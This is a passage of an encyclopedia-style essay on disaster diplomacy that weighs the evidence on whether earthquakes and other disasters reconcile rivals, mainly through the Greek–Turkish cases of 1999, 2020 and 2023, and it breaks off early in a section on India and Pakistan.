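# Disaster diplomacy and whether catastrophes reconcile rivals

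## What disaster diplomacy is and how it is tested

Disaster diplomacy is the study of whether and how disasters, and efforts to prevent or recover from them, affect conflict and cooperation. The term also covers the cooperation itself, as when two hostile governments send each other rescue teams. Both uses reflect a hope that people who suffer the same misfortune will see past their quarrel, and that their governments will follow them. Comfort (2000) argues in *Disaster* that a disaster suspends distrust between two peoples for a time, giving officials a chance to redefine the conflict around needs that both sides share.

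Scholars had studied the politics of disasters since at least the 1970s. Disaster diplomacy became a field of its own after 1999, when earthquakes struck Turkey in August and Greece in September and the two countries, old rivals, hurried to help each other. In 2000 the *Cambridge Review of International Affairs* published essays on whether disasters lead traditionally hostile countries to cooperate. James Ker-Lindsay wrote about the Greek and Turkish earthquakes, Michael Glantz about the hurricanes that threaten both Cuba and the United States, and Ailsa Holloway about the 1991–92 drought in southern Africa.

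Their answers differed. In Glantz's case, as Comfort summarises it in the closing essay, scientists in both countries had kept hurricane records for decades and exchanged some of them, but the two governments blocked wider cooperation. An American trade embargo dating from 1960 restricted goods, travel and much of the information itself. The outcome was far better in the drought Holloway studied. The Southern African Development Community, a regional organisation of South Africa's neighbours, moved food to the stricken countries with the help of South Africa's transport network and averted a famine, and relations with South Africa improved in the process. (South Africa was dismantling apartheid in the same years, so its neighbours had other reasons to deal with it.) In *Greek-Turkish rapprochement*, Ker-Lindsay (2000) argued that Greek and Turkish politicians and diplomats had begun to mend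 relations before the earthquakes, which at most multiplied and legitimised their efforts. Comfort concluded that disasters do change relations between states, though not always for the better and not always for long.

### Three claims and one finding

Discussions of disaster diplomacy often conflate three claims of very different strength. The strongest is that a disaster starts a reconciliation nobody was working on. A more modest claim is that a disaster acts as a catalyst, speeding up or strengthening diplomacy already under way. The weakest is that a disaster improves relations for some weeks or months before the old enmity returns. Evidence of a brief improvement is fairly easy to find, but it does not support the first claim, that disasters start reconciliations.

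Ilan Kelman, a disaster researcher who helped found the field, concludes from its case studies that disasters can catalyse cooperation but do not create it. His *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?* (2014) reports no case of new diplomacy based on disaster work alone. Where a disaster did help, the parties already had negotiations, trade, cultural ties or something similar to build on, and the help lasted weeks or months. Over years, the outcome depended instead on a change of leader, distrust, a belief that an old grievance matters more than a present need, or the benefits some people gain from conflict. His project website, Disaster Diplomacy, adds that disaster-related work sometimes makes conflict worse.

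The time limit in this finding applies only to the disaster's influence. What that influence helped bring about can last much longer. If an earthquake hurries two governments into a treaty, the treaty may last for decades even if the sympathy fades within months.

The finding is also hard to test because almost any two neighbouring states have trade, cultural ties and informal contacts. A researcher who looks for an earlier basis will nearly always find one, and then no case could count as a disaster creating diplomacy. For Greece and Turkey, Koukis, Kelman and Ganapati (2016), in *Greece-Turkey Disaster Diplomacy from Disaster Risk Reduction*, date the thaw to contacts between the two foreign ministers earlier in 1999, but note that other scholars trace it to 1996. Kelman grants that the starting point is hard to fix and that unexplored archives may yet hold a counterexample. The finding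 can be properly tested only if researchers specify beforehand which contacts count, such as direct talks between officials with authority to make concessions.

### What counts as a disaster, and what counts as success

A hazard is an event such as an earthquake or a storm, and a disaster is the harm it does to people who live in its way and cannot withstand it. Peters (2020), in *To Understand How Disasters Relate to Conflict and Peace*, stresses that human action and inaction turn a hazard into a disaster, which is why two earthquakes of equal magnitude can have very different death tolls. The distinction matters to diplomacy because people can blame somebody for deaths that better building or government would have prevented.

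A rivalry is a lasting hostile relationship in which two states expect and prepare for further conflict. Scholars disagree about how to identify one. Some count militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Others look at how the two governments perceive each other and what they quarrel about. Rapprochement is a sustained improvement in relations between former adversaries, short of settling every dispute. A disaster's effect on a civil war is weak evidence about its effect on a rivalry between states, because rebels can lay down their arms and become a political party, which no state can do.

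Accounts of disaster diplomacy often confuse four outcomes: exchanged aid, a pause in fighting, a narrow safety agreement and reconciliation. Exchanged aid is the most visible and usually requires the least, since a government can send tents to an enemy without conceding anything in the dispute. A pause in fighting requires more but may be just as insignificant. In the Philippines, where the army has long fought communist rebels, Kelman, Gaillard and Klimesova (2016), in *Disaster Diplomacy for Asia and the Middle East*, found that every truce after a disaster ended within weeks, some within days. When the Bulusan volcano erupted in 2006 and 2010, the ceasefires covered only the distribution of relief and lasted only as long as the eruption. A narrow safety agreement, for example on storm warnings or joint rescue teams, can last for years between hostile governments. Cuban and American hurricane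 scientists kept up their exchanges without reconciling their governments. Reconciliation, the outcome people hope for, requires adversaries to stop treating each other as enemies, and many rivals get no further than rapprochement.

Success in peacemaking is hard to measure even when no disaster is involved. In *Evaluating Interventions in History*, Stern and Druckman (2000) distinguish a reduction in violence from a changed relationship and note that the two don't always occur together. Progress in the Israeli–Palestinian talks of the 1990s directly provoked some bursts of extremist violence, and the immediate effect of that violence was to bring the negotiators closer together. Judged by the number of attacks, the talks would have appeared to be failing in those weeks.

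Yim, Callaway and colleagues (2009), in *Disaster Diplomacy*, found that the field lacked both an agreed definition and agreed measures of success. Their example was the American relief effort in Aceh, an Indonesian province devastated by the 2004 tsunami. Some experts called the effort disaster diplomacy because Indonesians came to think better of the United States. Others applied a stricter standard and did not use the term until August 2005, when the Indonesian government and Acehnese separatists signed a peace memorandum. The first standard concerns Indonesian views of the United States and the second concerns a conflict within Indonesia, so researchers can report success or failure from the same events depending on which they use. Koukis and colleagues accept the criticism about definitions. Kelman nonetheless keeps the definitions deliberately broad on his website, including epidemics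 and slow droughts, prevention as well as relief, and conflicts between parties of any size.

### Why the claims are hard to test

The simplest test compares relations before and after a disaster, but it can be badly wrong. In an invented example, two states' troops clash at the border 20 times in year 1, 17 times in year 2, 14 in year 3 and 11 in year 4. An earthquake hits both countries at the end of year 4, and the troops clash 4 times in year 5 and 5 times in year 6. The average falls from 15.5 clashes a year before the earthquake to 4.5 afterwards, so someone comparing only these averages would conclude that the earthquake reduced clashes by 11 a year. But clashes were already falling by 3 a year, so it is better to compare years 5 and 6 with the 8 and 5 clashes expected if that trend had continued.

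| Year | Actual clashes | Clashes if the earlier trend had continued | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Measured against the trend, the earthquake could then account for 4 fewer clashes in the first year and no reduction in the second, a brief improvement during a thaw that had other causes. The simple comparison can also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose clashes had been rising by 3 a year, from 5 to 14, and then stayed at 14 for two years after the earthquake. Relations would seem to have worsened because of the earthquake, since the average rose from 9.5 to 14, even though the earlier trend would have led to 17 clashes in the first year and 20 in the second.

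Projecting a trend is a guess. In the first version of the example, the line falls below zero clashes in year 8, so the projection cannot be used for long. Projection would also attribute to the earthquake the effects of any election held in the same month. Comparing the rivals with similar ones that had no disaster helps, where such rivals exist. The result also depends on when the observer stops counting. The effect is 4 clashes a year if the count stops after year 5, but 2 if it stops after year 6. Real cases have the same problem over longer periods, and *Disaster diplomacy in Jammu and Kashmir*, a study of that disputed Himalayan region, notes that long-term case studies had been missing from the literature.

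Greece and Turkey became a famous example because good relations followed the earthquakes, but cases chosen for their outcomes cannot show how often those outcomes occur. On 30 October 2020 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than a hundred people on Turkey's Aegean coast, and some analysts again expected relations to improve. Yildiz (2020), in *Disaster Diplomacy Will Not Reconcile Turkey and Greece*, expected no improvement because the relationship was deteriorating, whereas the earlier earthquakes had struck when it was already improving. Yildiz wrote only a week after the 2020 earthquake, so the article is a forecast rather than a test. Any count of how often disasters reconcile rivals must still include 2020, along with the disasters between rivals that drew no comment because nothing came of them.

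Treating disasters as accidents from outside politics creates a less obvious difficulty. Reinhardt and Lutmar (2022) explain in *Disaster diplomacy* that scholars have often regarded disasters as shocks that, unlike wars or changes of regime, have nothing to do with a particular rivalry. They instead see disasters as products of society, and raise the possibility that the same factors cause both disasters and conflict. The timing of an earthquake is independent of politics, but its death toll can depend on it. A poor state at war may lose more people to the same tremor, and its poverty may also be prolonging the war. A study that selects disasters by the number of deaths is therefore selecting partly by politics. *Does disaster contribute to armed conflict?* (Caso, Hilhorst and colleagues, 2024) starts from the related puzzle that disasters and armed conflicts often occur together, which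 does not establish that disasters trigger or fuel the fighting.

Case studies are best at establishing the order of events and the motives of those involved. Letters and interviews can reveal that two ministers were in touch before an earthquake, which refutes the claim that the earthquake started their talks. The same sources may show that a leader used a disaster to justify a concession he already wanted to make. Case studies cannot show what would have happened without the disaster, or how typical the case is.

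Finding out what typically happens requires many cases. In *Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry*, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied whether rapid-onset disasters, those that strike within hours or days, shortened the time between militarized disputes from 1900 to 2010. They found that the time did shorten, most of all for rivals with serious internal strife and several enemies at once. This result describes a tendency, so there may be exceptions. It also covers only disputes, so it would not reflect a trade agreement or a joint rescue team. Statistical work is also limited by faults in its data. Peters objects to measuring disasters and conflicts solely as events with figures for death and damage, because both grow out of processes that begin long before.

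In *Contention, cooperation, and context*, Canavan and Ide (2024) reviewed peer-reviewed research from 2000 to 2022 on disasters and political conflict. Disasters raised the risk of conflict in 55 percent of the studies and lowered it in 23 percent. Much depended on earlier instability, inequality, the quality of government and outside support. These percentages count studies rather than disasters, and the results vary considerably with the type of disaster and the form of conflict, so they do not give the odds for a particular pair of rival states.

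### Routes from disaster to cooperation or hostility

Averages of this sort also leave open how a disaster would do its work. Enia (2008), in *Peace in its Wake?*, asks whether cooperation on relief spills over into the wider quarrel, or whether a disaster changes what people think of their enemies. The main candidates, some leading to cooperation and some to hostility, are these:

- A disaster gives leaders who are already talking an occasion to move faster and a justification to offer at home.
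- Public sympathy for the victims lowers the audience cost of a friendly gesture, meaning the political price a leader pays at home for acting against what the public expects.
- Aid between enemies builds goodwill, which may or may not last.
- Losses and the prospect of reconstruction money change what each side in a civil war stands to gain from a settlement.
- Damage to fighters and their supplies forces a pause in a civil war.
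- A government that has failed its own people turns their anger on a foreign enemy.
- After a disaster that people caused, such as a reactor accident or a failure of an AI system, states agree on rules to prevent another, or fall out over who was to blame.

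## Speeding up talks already under way in Greece and Turkey

Greece and Turkey are the standard example of a disaster speeding up diplomacy that had already begun. Researchers can also test the effect more than once, which is rare in this field, because major earthquakes struck in 1999, 2020 and 2023 and relations between the two governments were different each time.

Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952, but they came close to war over Cyprus in 1974 and over the Aegean Sea in 1976, 1987 and 1996. Turkey sent troops to Cyprus after a coup there that the military government in Athens supported, and the island has been divided ever since. In the Aegean, where Greek islands lie close to the Turkish coast, the two governments disagree about how far each country's waters, airspace and seabed rights extend. Greece claims the right to widen its territorial waters from six nautical miles to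 twelve. Turkey objects that this would turn the Aegean into a Greek sea, and in 1995 its parliament declared that it would treat this as a cause for war.

### From the brink of war to an exchange of letters

The 1996 crisis began when a Turkish cargo boat ran aground near two uninhabited islets that Greeks call Imia and Turks call Kardak. The captain at first refused Greek help, saying he was in Turkish waters. According to Koukis and colleagues, a Greek mayor then raised the Greek flag on the rock, Turkish journalists replaced it with a Turkish one, and Greece sent soldiers. The two navies stopped short of fighting only after the United States intervened.

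Relations stayed bad for three more years. In 1997 the European Union declined to make Turkey a candidate for membership, partly because of Greek opposition. Greek Cypriots planned to deploy Russian S-300 missiles, which Turkey treated as a cause for war, but then agreed with Athens to station the missiles on Crete instead (AIM, *Greek-Turkish Amazing Rapprochement*, 2000). In early 1999, Turkish agents in Kenya seized Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a militant group at war with the Turkish state. He had been hiding in the Greek embassy there, and Turkey's president said that Greece belonged on the list of countries that support terrorism.

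Three ministers resigned over the scandal, and George Papandreou became foreign minister (Kuşku 2008, *The Shadow of past rivalry*). Mert Uzuner (2025) argues in *Eastern Mediterranean and Limits of Disaster Diplomacy in Greek-Turkish Relations* that the affair showed the hardliners' policy had failed. The prime minister, Costas Simitis, had not known about the operation. He and Papandreou now had room to try the more conciliatory approach they preferred.

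The Kosovo war that spring gave both governments a reason to talk, since neither wanted fighting to spread through the Balkans. *Greece/Turkey* (Papasotiriou and Bayramli, 1999), a news report from the day after the Athens earthquake, dates the improvement to those months, when Papandreou quietly built contacts with Turkish officials on security. In May the Turkish foreign minister, İsmail Cem, wrote to him proposing an agreement on fighting terrorism, which Cem thought would make the older disputes easier to approach. Papandreou offered in reply to cooperate on tourism, culture, the environment and crime. Over the summer a working group discussed these minor subjects but not sovereignty.

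When a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck Turkey's İzmit region on 17 August, killing more than 17,000 people, two ministers with authority to make concessions had already been in direct contact for about three months. That contact was a much firmer basis for reconciliation than the trade and cultural ties that almost any neighbours have. A weaker earthquake hit Athens on 7 September and killed 143 people. At a summit in Helsinki in December, Greece dropped its veto and the EU accepted Turkey as a candidate. The following month, Papandreou made the first official visit to Turkey by a Greek foreign minister since 1962.

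### What the earthquakes added

Three Greek military transport planes carrying people and aid landed in Istanbul the day after the İzmit earthquake. For *The Emergence of a Greek-Turkish Cooperation System*, Vathakou (2007) interviewed more than twenty Greek and Turkish politicians, diplomats, journalists and others, and found little planning behind the effort. Greece's consul-general in Istanbul told her that Greek agencies had been competing to appear on television. Delivering the aid still required daily contact between Greek and Turkish officials, who had seldom shared a practical task before.

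Most people learned of the aid through the news, and the story grew because Greek and Turkish newspapers kept reporting on each other. Stelios Berberakis, the Athens correspondent of the Turkish daily *Sabah*, read a Greek article about a sudden change of feeling and took a camera to the hospitals where Greeks were giving blood. *Sabah* carried his first reports on 19 August and moved the story to its front page two days later, under the headline "Neighbour, We Could Not Have Known You Are Like That". The Greek daily *Ta Nea* had published an article called "We Are All Turks" and started a campaign for homeless and orphaned children. *Hürriyet*, a right-wing Turkish paper, reprinted part of the article and on 23 August printed its thanks in Greek, which the Greek press then reported. The writer of "We Are All Turks" was thinking of international solidarity and did not specialise in Turkey.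 He learned only three years later that *Hürriyet* had reprinted his work.

The foreign news editor of NTV, a Turkish channel, gave Vathakou three reasons for running these stories: Greek aid was surprising and therefore news, a competitor already had the story, and his colleagues wanted to make up for the media's harmful role in the Imia/Kardak crisis. Many of the journalists who first described the new mood had attended joint Greek–Turkish workshops between 1996 and 1999, so even the spontaneous side of the thaw drew on contacts from before the earthquake.

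After the Athens earthquake, Turkey helped Greece in return. Volunteers from the Turkish rescue group AKUT pulled a Greek boy from the rubble, and Turkish papers wished Greece a quick recovery in both Greek and Turkish. In *Momentary Partners*, Stelgias (2023) counts this among the reasons the episode worked so well, because the help had become mutual.

The disaster helped diplomacy most by making concessions to Turkey less politically risky for the Greek government. Greeks saw their veto on Turkey's EU candidacy as a key position in the contest with Ankara, and any government that gave it up could expect a furious reaction. According to Vathakou, senior officials in the Greek foreign ministry saw that sympathy for the victims would reduce public anger if Greece let EU money go to Turkey and changed its position at Helsinki. In early September, shortly before the Athens earthquake, Papandreou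 told reporters at a meeting of EU foreign ministers that Greece now supported candidate status if Turkey met the EU's criteria.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that lifting the veto would bring a government a benefit of 6, in security and standing abroad, and a political penalty of 8 at home. The government leaves the veto in place. Public sympathy after an earthquake then lowers the penalty to 5 for a few months, and lifting the veto becomes worthwhile. If the benefit were 9, the government would have lifted the veto anyway, and the earthquake would only have made the step easier or quicker. With a benefit of 2, the same sympathy would not be enough. A disaster can therefore lead to a change in policy when leaders already want one and are held back mainly by the penalty at home, but it does very little when they do not want one. Lifting the veto was also hard to reverse, since Greece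 could not take back Turkey's candidacy on its own after Helsinki.

### How large a part the earthquakes played

Ker-Lindsay, whose 2000 article put diplomacy first, later wrote a detailed account of the events of 1999 in the book *Crisis and Conciliation*. According to Rumelili's (2009) review, the book presents Greece as the main driver and Turkey as doing little of substance after Cem's letter. Turkey would not reopen the Halki seminary, a Greek Orthodox school near Istanbul, in exchange for an end to the veto, although the American president had suggested it. Greece therefore looked to its EU partners for something in return for its concession, and they linked Turkey's path to membership to the settlement of its disputes with Greece. The lack of a Turkish gesture that autumn suggests that sympathy was not driving policy on both sides.

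Rumelili disputes part of this. She calls Turkey reactive rather than inactive, and sees linking EU membership to the disputes as the purpose of the new Greek policy, since Athens had concluded that a Turkey anchored in Europe would be a safer neighbour. But that reasoning, too, did not depend on an earthquake. The political scientist Ahmet Evin, whom Kuşku cites, also thinks that some analysts give too much weight to the sympathy of 1999. Yildiz notes that a politician from Turkey's hardline Nationalist Action Party who endorsed the friendship credited Greek help against the PKK as well as the fraternity after the earthquakes.

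Vathakou gives the İzmit earthquake a much larger role. She compares it to the butterfly in chaos theory whose wingbeat sets off a distant storm. In her account, the reactions of newspapers, charities, town halls and ministries amplified one another until both governments had to adapt to a public mood they had not created. Her chronology is good evidence that the mood did not start with them. Papandreou publicly encouraged the aid campaign on 24 August, a week after the earthquake, when Greeks had already collected tons of supplies. The mayor of Sapes, in north-eastern Greece, told her that other mayors found the courage to visit Turkey only after the earthquake. Within the EU, governments friendly to Turkey used the disaster to reopen the question of its candidacy, which put Greek officials under more pressure abroad just as they gained more freedom at home.

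The public mood did not necessarily produce the rapprochement. Vathakou's article dates the discussions that led to the first nine agreements to the spring of 1999, and says that part of the Greek government had long wanted to change its policy towards Turkey. Turkey's ambassador in Athens told her that the earthquake had moved onto an avenue something that "had begun in a narrow road", which is close to Ker-Lindsay's position. The disagreement is narrower than the butterfly image suggests, and concerns whether Simitis and Papandreou would have lifted the veto that December without the earthquakes. In the terms of the example, was the policy already worth 9 to them, or only 6? A cabinet decision to lift the veto from before 17 August would settle the point in Ker-Lindsay's favour. The interviews supporting the other side are valuable, but the officials who gave them already knew the outcome.

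An earlier thaw allows a rough comparison. In February 1988 the prime ministers Andreas Papandreou (George's father) and Turgut Özal met in Davos and agreed to build up relations on minor issues, much as the foreign ministers did eleven years later. No comparable burst of public feeling followed, later governments let the programme lapse, and by 1996 the two navies were in a standoff. This fits the idea that talks on minor issues need some outside push. But the prospect of EU membership was also much weaker in 1988, so nobody can say whether the later thaw survived because of the earthquakes or because of Helsinki.

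In Diplomatic Courier's *A Friend in Need Temporarily*, Kelman contends that public enthusiasm may also have endangered the talks, which needed time, because the press and the public demanded quick results, though the talks survived. On the available evidence, the earthquakes did not start the rapprochement, but they probably made the most contentious Greek concession considerably easier and may have brought it forward.

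### What the thaw produced

Before 1999 Greece and Turkey had signed 19 bilateral agreements, ten of them in the 1920s and 1930s. They signed dozens over the next ten years and another 21 agreements and memoranda in May 2010, when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, visited Athens with ten ministers and more than a hundred business people. They also adopted 24 confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or notice of military exercises, which lower the risk of misunderstanding. Koukis and colleagues, who collect these figures, put trade between the two countries in 2008 at €3.6 billion, about six times the 1998 level.

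Sixfold growth in trade over ten years averages nearly 20 percent a year. That is impressive, but the figure is based on only two endpoints, and Turkey's customs union with the EU, which dates from 1996, would have raised trade anyway. Greek investment in Turkey, which had reached more than €6.5 billion by 2009, also calls for caution, because much of it came from one Greek bank's takeover of a Turkish bank for about $4.5 billion.

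How the two governments handled trouble is better evidence that their relationship had changed. In 2005 a new quarrel over Imia/Kardak began while the Greek foreign minister was visiting Ankara, but it did not escalate. In May 2006 a Greek pilot died while intercepting a Turkish military aircraft near the island of Karpathos. The foreign ministers expressed regret and agreed not to let the death interfere with the rapprochement. Ten years earlier, both countries had sent warships in a dispute over a flag on a rock. The parties that came to power in Turkey in 2003 and in Greece in 2004 continued their predecessors' policy, so it no longer depended on Cem and Papandreou.

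The project most directly connected to the earthquakes achieved the least. Cem and Papandreou announced a joint disaster response unit in 1999, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it unanimously that November. A protocol followed two years later, providing for two national teams of 40 people each, which would stay at their home bases and come together for training and for earthquakes, floods and landslides around the Mediterranean. The UN Secretary-General's later report, *Turkey/Greece*, describes UN officials still helping to work out how the unit would function. Its members held a map exercise in 2006 and a seminar in 2007. Their first live exercise, with 15 Greek and 10 Turkish rescuers in the ruins of an Athens factory, took place in December 2010, more than eleven years after the earthquakes. Koukis and colleagues list these drills but mention no deployment to a disaster.

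The territorial dispute hindered other work on disasters. Greek and Turkish scientists helped set up tsunami warnings for the eastern Mediterranean, but neither country's centre shared live data from its tide gauges. An EU-funded programme for the border region collapsed in 2006 because Turkey wanted to redefine the term "cross-border" and Greece refused. Local officials sometimes cooperated more successfully. In November 2007 the prefects on either side of the Evros river, which forms the land border, met daily to reinforce its banks and save a Greek village from flooding.

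None of the agreements dealt with sovereignty. At Helsinki, EU leaders had urged candidate countries to settle border disputes or, failing that, to take them to the International Court of Justice, but the Greek government did not insist on this before the EU agreed in late 2004 to open membership talks with Turkey. The disputes were, in Rumelili's phrase, "put to sleep". She did not think this such a bad result, and cited Greece's airspace as a precedent. Greece extended it to ten nautical miles in 1931, and Turkey did not dispute the limit until 1975, after the two had fallen out over Cyprus. But the same case shows that a dormant dispute can return as soon as relations sour for some other reason.

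### October 2020

Relations soured in the 2010s. Mert Uzuner traces the decline to the discovery of gas in the eastern Mediterranean, which raised the value of the disputed seabed, and to Turkey's fading hopes of joining the EU. Those hopes had been much of what held the 1999 bargain together. In 2019 Turkey signed a maritime agreement with Libya's government that Greece rejected as unlawful, and in 2020 a Greek and a Turkish frigate collided during a standoff over Turkish exploration at sea.

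The earthquake of 30 October 2020 struck Turkey's Aegean coast during this quarrel. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, made a rare telephone call to Erdoğan, by then president, to offer condolences. Both men published messages of solidarity, and Washington praised the "earthquake diplomacy". Yildiz reports that a couple of days after the call, Turkey issued a naval warning that extended the mission of the *Oruç Reis*, the research ship at the centre of the quarrel.

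Yildiz correctly forecast that no thaw would follow. In May 2022 Mitsotakis complained to the US Congress about Turkish overflights and asked Washington not to sell Turkey arms. Erdoğan responded that Mitsotakis no longer existed for him and that he would never agree to meet him. The same year Erdoğan said that Turkey "may come one night suddenly", a song lyric that both Turks and Greeks associate with the 1974 landing in Cyprus.

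The 2020 earthquake is a less decisive test than it appears. It killed a small fraction of the number who died in 1999, so a weaker public response might explain the outcome as well as worsening relations do. Germany had also been working since the summer to restart exploratory talks between the two governments, so diplomacy was not wholly absent. A disaster seems to need more than an existing diplomatic channel to have much effect. In 1999 the Greek government was also looking for a way to change its policy, and in 2020 neither government was.

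### February 2023 and the Athens Declaration

On 6 February 2023, earthquakes in south-eastern Turkey killed more than 50,000 people. Greek rescuers arrived the next day, and Mitsotakis posted a message in Turkish about Greeks and Turks working together to save lives. *Sending humanitarian aid from Greece to Turkey* (Σερέτη, 2023) lists 7,500 blankets, 1,500 beds and 500 tents among the supplies that followed. The disaster affected some 13 million people, so aid on this scale could influence relations only through what people saw and read about it. Greece's foreign minister toured the ruins with his Turkish counterpart on 12 February. When a train collision in central Greece killed at least 57 people at the end of the month, Turkey offered condolences and support.

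By March the two governments were backing each other's candidates for international bodies. Both leaders won re-election that spring and summer. They resumed contacts at a NATO summit in July and signed the Athens Declaration on Friendly Relations and Good-Neighbourliness on 7 December.

Analysts disagreed about the cause from the start. Euronews reported in May 2023 that Soner Cagaptay, of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, credited Greek aid with changing the mood in Turkey, while Alexandros Diakopoulos, a former Greek national security adviser, thought the two countries' positions were too far apart to speak of a new page. Other explanations are that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made NATO unity more valuable, and that Turkey was in economic difficulty and had begun to suffer from its regional isolation. These were good reasons for a change of course, but they don't explain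 its timing well, because the break between Erdoğan and Mitsotakis came three months after the invasion of February 2022.

The elections are a more awkward rival explanation because people have used them to predict opposite things. Even before the earthquakes, according to Euronews, some analysts had forecast calm in the run-up to the elections. Mert Uzuner observes that nationalist rhetoric tends to rise as elections approach, which would mean that the earthquakes interrupted a quarrel that was otherwise going to get worse. An electoral truce could explain a quiet spring, but not why relations kept improving after the elections. Re-election may have helped, since leaders who have just won have less to fear from nationalist opponents.

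Most likely, the earthquakes hastened the end of the public quarrel, and strategic and economic interests sustained the improvement through to December. Stelgias reconciles the episode with the usual finding by saying that leaders on both sides had recently become more open to dialogue. He offers much less evidence for this than the letters and the working group provide for 1999, and Erdoğan had refused to meet Mitsotakis only nine months before the earthquakes. Private contacts may well have resumed without the public knowing, as they had in the spring of 1999. If they had not, 2023 is a closer example than 1999 of a disaster restarting diplomacy that one leader had publicly ended.

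### How long the improvement lasted

Erdoğan and Mitsotakis met in Ankara on 11 February 2026. Their *Joint Declaration* (2026), published by the Greek Prime Minister's Office, reaffirms the Athens Declaration, sets a target of $10 billion in annual trade by the end of the decade and promises further talks on confidence-building measures. It also revives a 2010 joint committee on the Evros river, which suggests that such bodies can lapse without being abolished. The declaration does not resolve the disputes over territorial waters or the seabed.

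The rest of the year was less friendly. Al-Monitor's *Turkey and Greece's intelligence chiefs hold rare talks* (2026) reports that Turkey had warned Greece about an arms race and that Greece was planning to buy an Israeli air defence system for $4 billion. The two intelligence chiefs met secretly in Athens in late August to discuss the tension, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish, Greek spy chiefs discuss Aegean tension in rare meeting*. *Türkiye ve Yunanistan arasında yeni toplantı gerçekleşti*, by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, describes the atmosphere at a new round of confidence-building talks in Crete as positive. On 22 November the Greek newspaper Ethnos, in *Ελληνοτουρκικά* (2026), asked what was left of the "calm waters", with a planned electricity cable to Cyprus and surveys by the oil company Chevron among the points of friction. Six days later Erdoğan received Greece's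 president, Konstantinos Tasoulas, whose office is largely ceremonial. They talked for about 35 minutes, and Erdoğan called for progress on minority issues, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye, Greece have significant potential for cooperation in all areas*. Xinhua's *Turkish president calls for Aegean stability in talks with Greek counterpart* (2026) lists territorial waters, the continental shelf, offshore energy and airspace as unresolved disputes.

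| | 1999 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 17,000 in Turkey, 143 in Greece | More than 100 | More than 50,000 in Turkey |
| Relations beforehand | Improving, with ministers in direct talks | Worsening, with navies in a standoff | Hostile in public, with growing reasons to change course |
| Next major step | EU candidacy after four months | No thaw | Athens Declaration after ten months |

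The table gives some support to the view that political conditions determine how an earthquake affects relations, but three cases cannot prove it. The two deadliest earthquakes preceded the two improvements, so the number of deaths predicts the outcomes just as well as the state of relations does. Telling the two explanations apart would require a very deadly earthquake at a time when relations were worsening and neither government wanted to repair them. Greece and Turkey have not had one since 1999. The details of 1999 still favour the political explanation, because the letters came before the earthquakes and the officials who wanted to lift the veto can be identified by ministry.

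Mert Uzuner dates the end of the thaw between Greece and Turkey to about 2010, roughly a decade after it began, and Koukis and colleagues still regarded relations as growing stronger when they wrote in 2016. Stelgias calls the first wave of disaster diplomacy short-lived, which is fair if it means the blood donations and the headlines but misleading as a description of the rapprochement. Some of what the two governments built outlasted even the crisis of 2020. In February 2026, Erdoğan and Mitsotakis met at the council that Erdoğan and George Papandreou, by then prime minister, had launched in Athens in 2010.

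## Public sympathy as pressure on leaders in India and Pakistan

In Greece in 1999, public sympathy protected ministers who already wanted to be friendlier to Turkey. In *Avalanches and Olive Branches*, Akcinaroglu, DiCicco and Radziszewski (2011) make the bolder argument that sympathy can push leaders who would rather stay hostile, and they examine it in two rivalries, Greece–Turkey and India–Pakistan. In their account, people see suffering across the border, express compassion for the victims and come to support better relations. A leader who stays hostile then defies public expectations and incurs an audience cost.

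Their study combines content analysis, which sorts texts into categories and counts them, with time-series analysis, which tracks a measure over a long period to see when it shifts. They conclude that an earthquake can promote rapprochement, but that routine violence discourages the public from supporting it. This includes violence between religious or ethnic communities, known as communal violence, which they think helps explain why India and Pakistan fared worse than Greece and Turkey. Neither method easily shows who influenced whom, since a government that wants a thaw may encourage friendlier newspaper coverage as well as respond to it.

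Two of the three researchers later described a weaker effect. In *Coronavirus, Communal Violence, and the Politics of Rivalry in India and Pakistan*, Radziszewski and DiCicco (2020) write that a disaster reduces conflict only when leaders are interested in rapprochement but fear public opposition. On that view, public sympathy makes it easier for willing leaders to act, as it did in Greece, but does not put pressure on unwilling ones.

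In the invented figures for the Greek case, a friendly step brought a benefit of 2 and a penalty of 5, so it was worth −3 even after the earthquake. If voters also impose a penalty of 4 for doing nothing, even an unwilling government takes the friendly step, because −3 is better than −4. The stronger claim therefore requires people to be angry at their own leaders for staying hostile, which is a much stronger reaction than tolerating a kind gesture.

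### Where the chain can break

A disaster may not prompt any compassion. During the first months of Covid-19 in 2020, India and Pakistan had their worst cross-border fighting in two years. Radziszewski and DiCicco point out that a pandemic lasts for months and exposes weak government, which gives leaders a reason to blame others. In India, where Muslims made up about 14 percent of the population, false stories spread on social media that Muslims were deliberately infecting people.

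Compassion can also look more widespread than it is. In April 2021, when Indian hospitals ran short of oxygen, a Pakistani welfare organisation offered to obtain some, and #PakistanStandsWithIndia became one of the top hashtags in Pakistan. Yoo, Palakodety and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy and Hope*, collected more than 309,000 tweets over two weeks. Among the tweets they could trace to Pakistan, those with friendly hashtags outnumbered those demanding that India apologise to Kashmir by nearly six to one. But three annotators who read 1,000 of the tweets with friendly hashtags, from all countries, judged only 444 supportive. Some of the others said India deserved its suffering, and some were advertisements.

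People may feel sincere compassion without demanding anything of their government. A Pakistani who prays for Indian patients has not taken a position on Kashmir, and a government can satisfy a sympathetic public just by sending blankets. Leaders also differ in how much they have to fear from voters. General Pervez Musharraf, who ruled Pakistan during the earthquakes of 2001 and 2005, had come to power in a coup and probably worried more about the army than about the next election.

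### A telephone call after the Gujarat earthquake

India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since the partition of British India in 1947. Both claim the whole region, and a ceasefire line called the Line of Control separates the parts they hold. An insurgency began on the Indian side in 1989, and India accuses Pakistan of supporting it.

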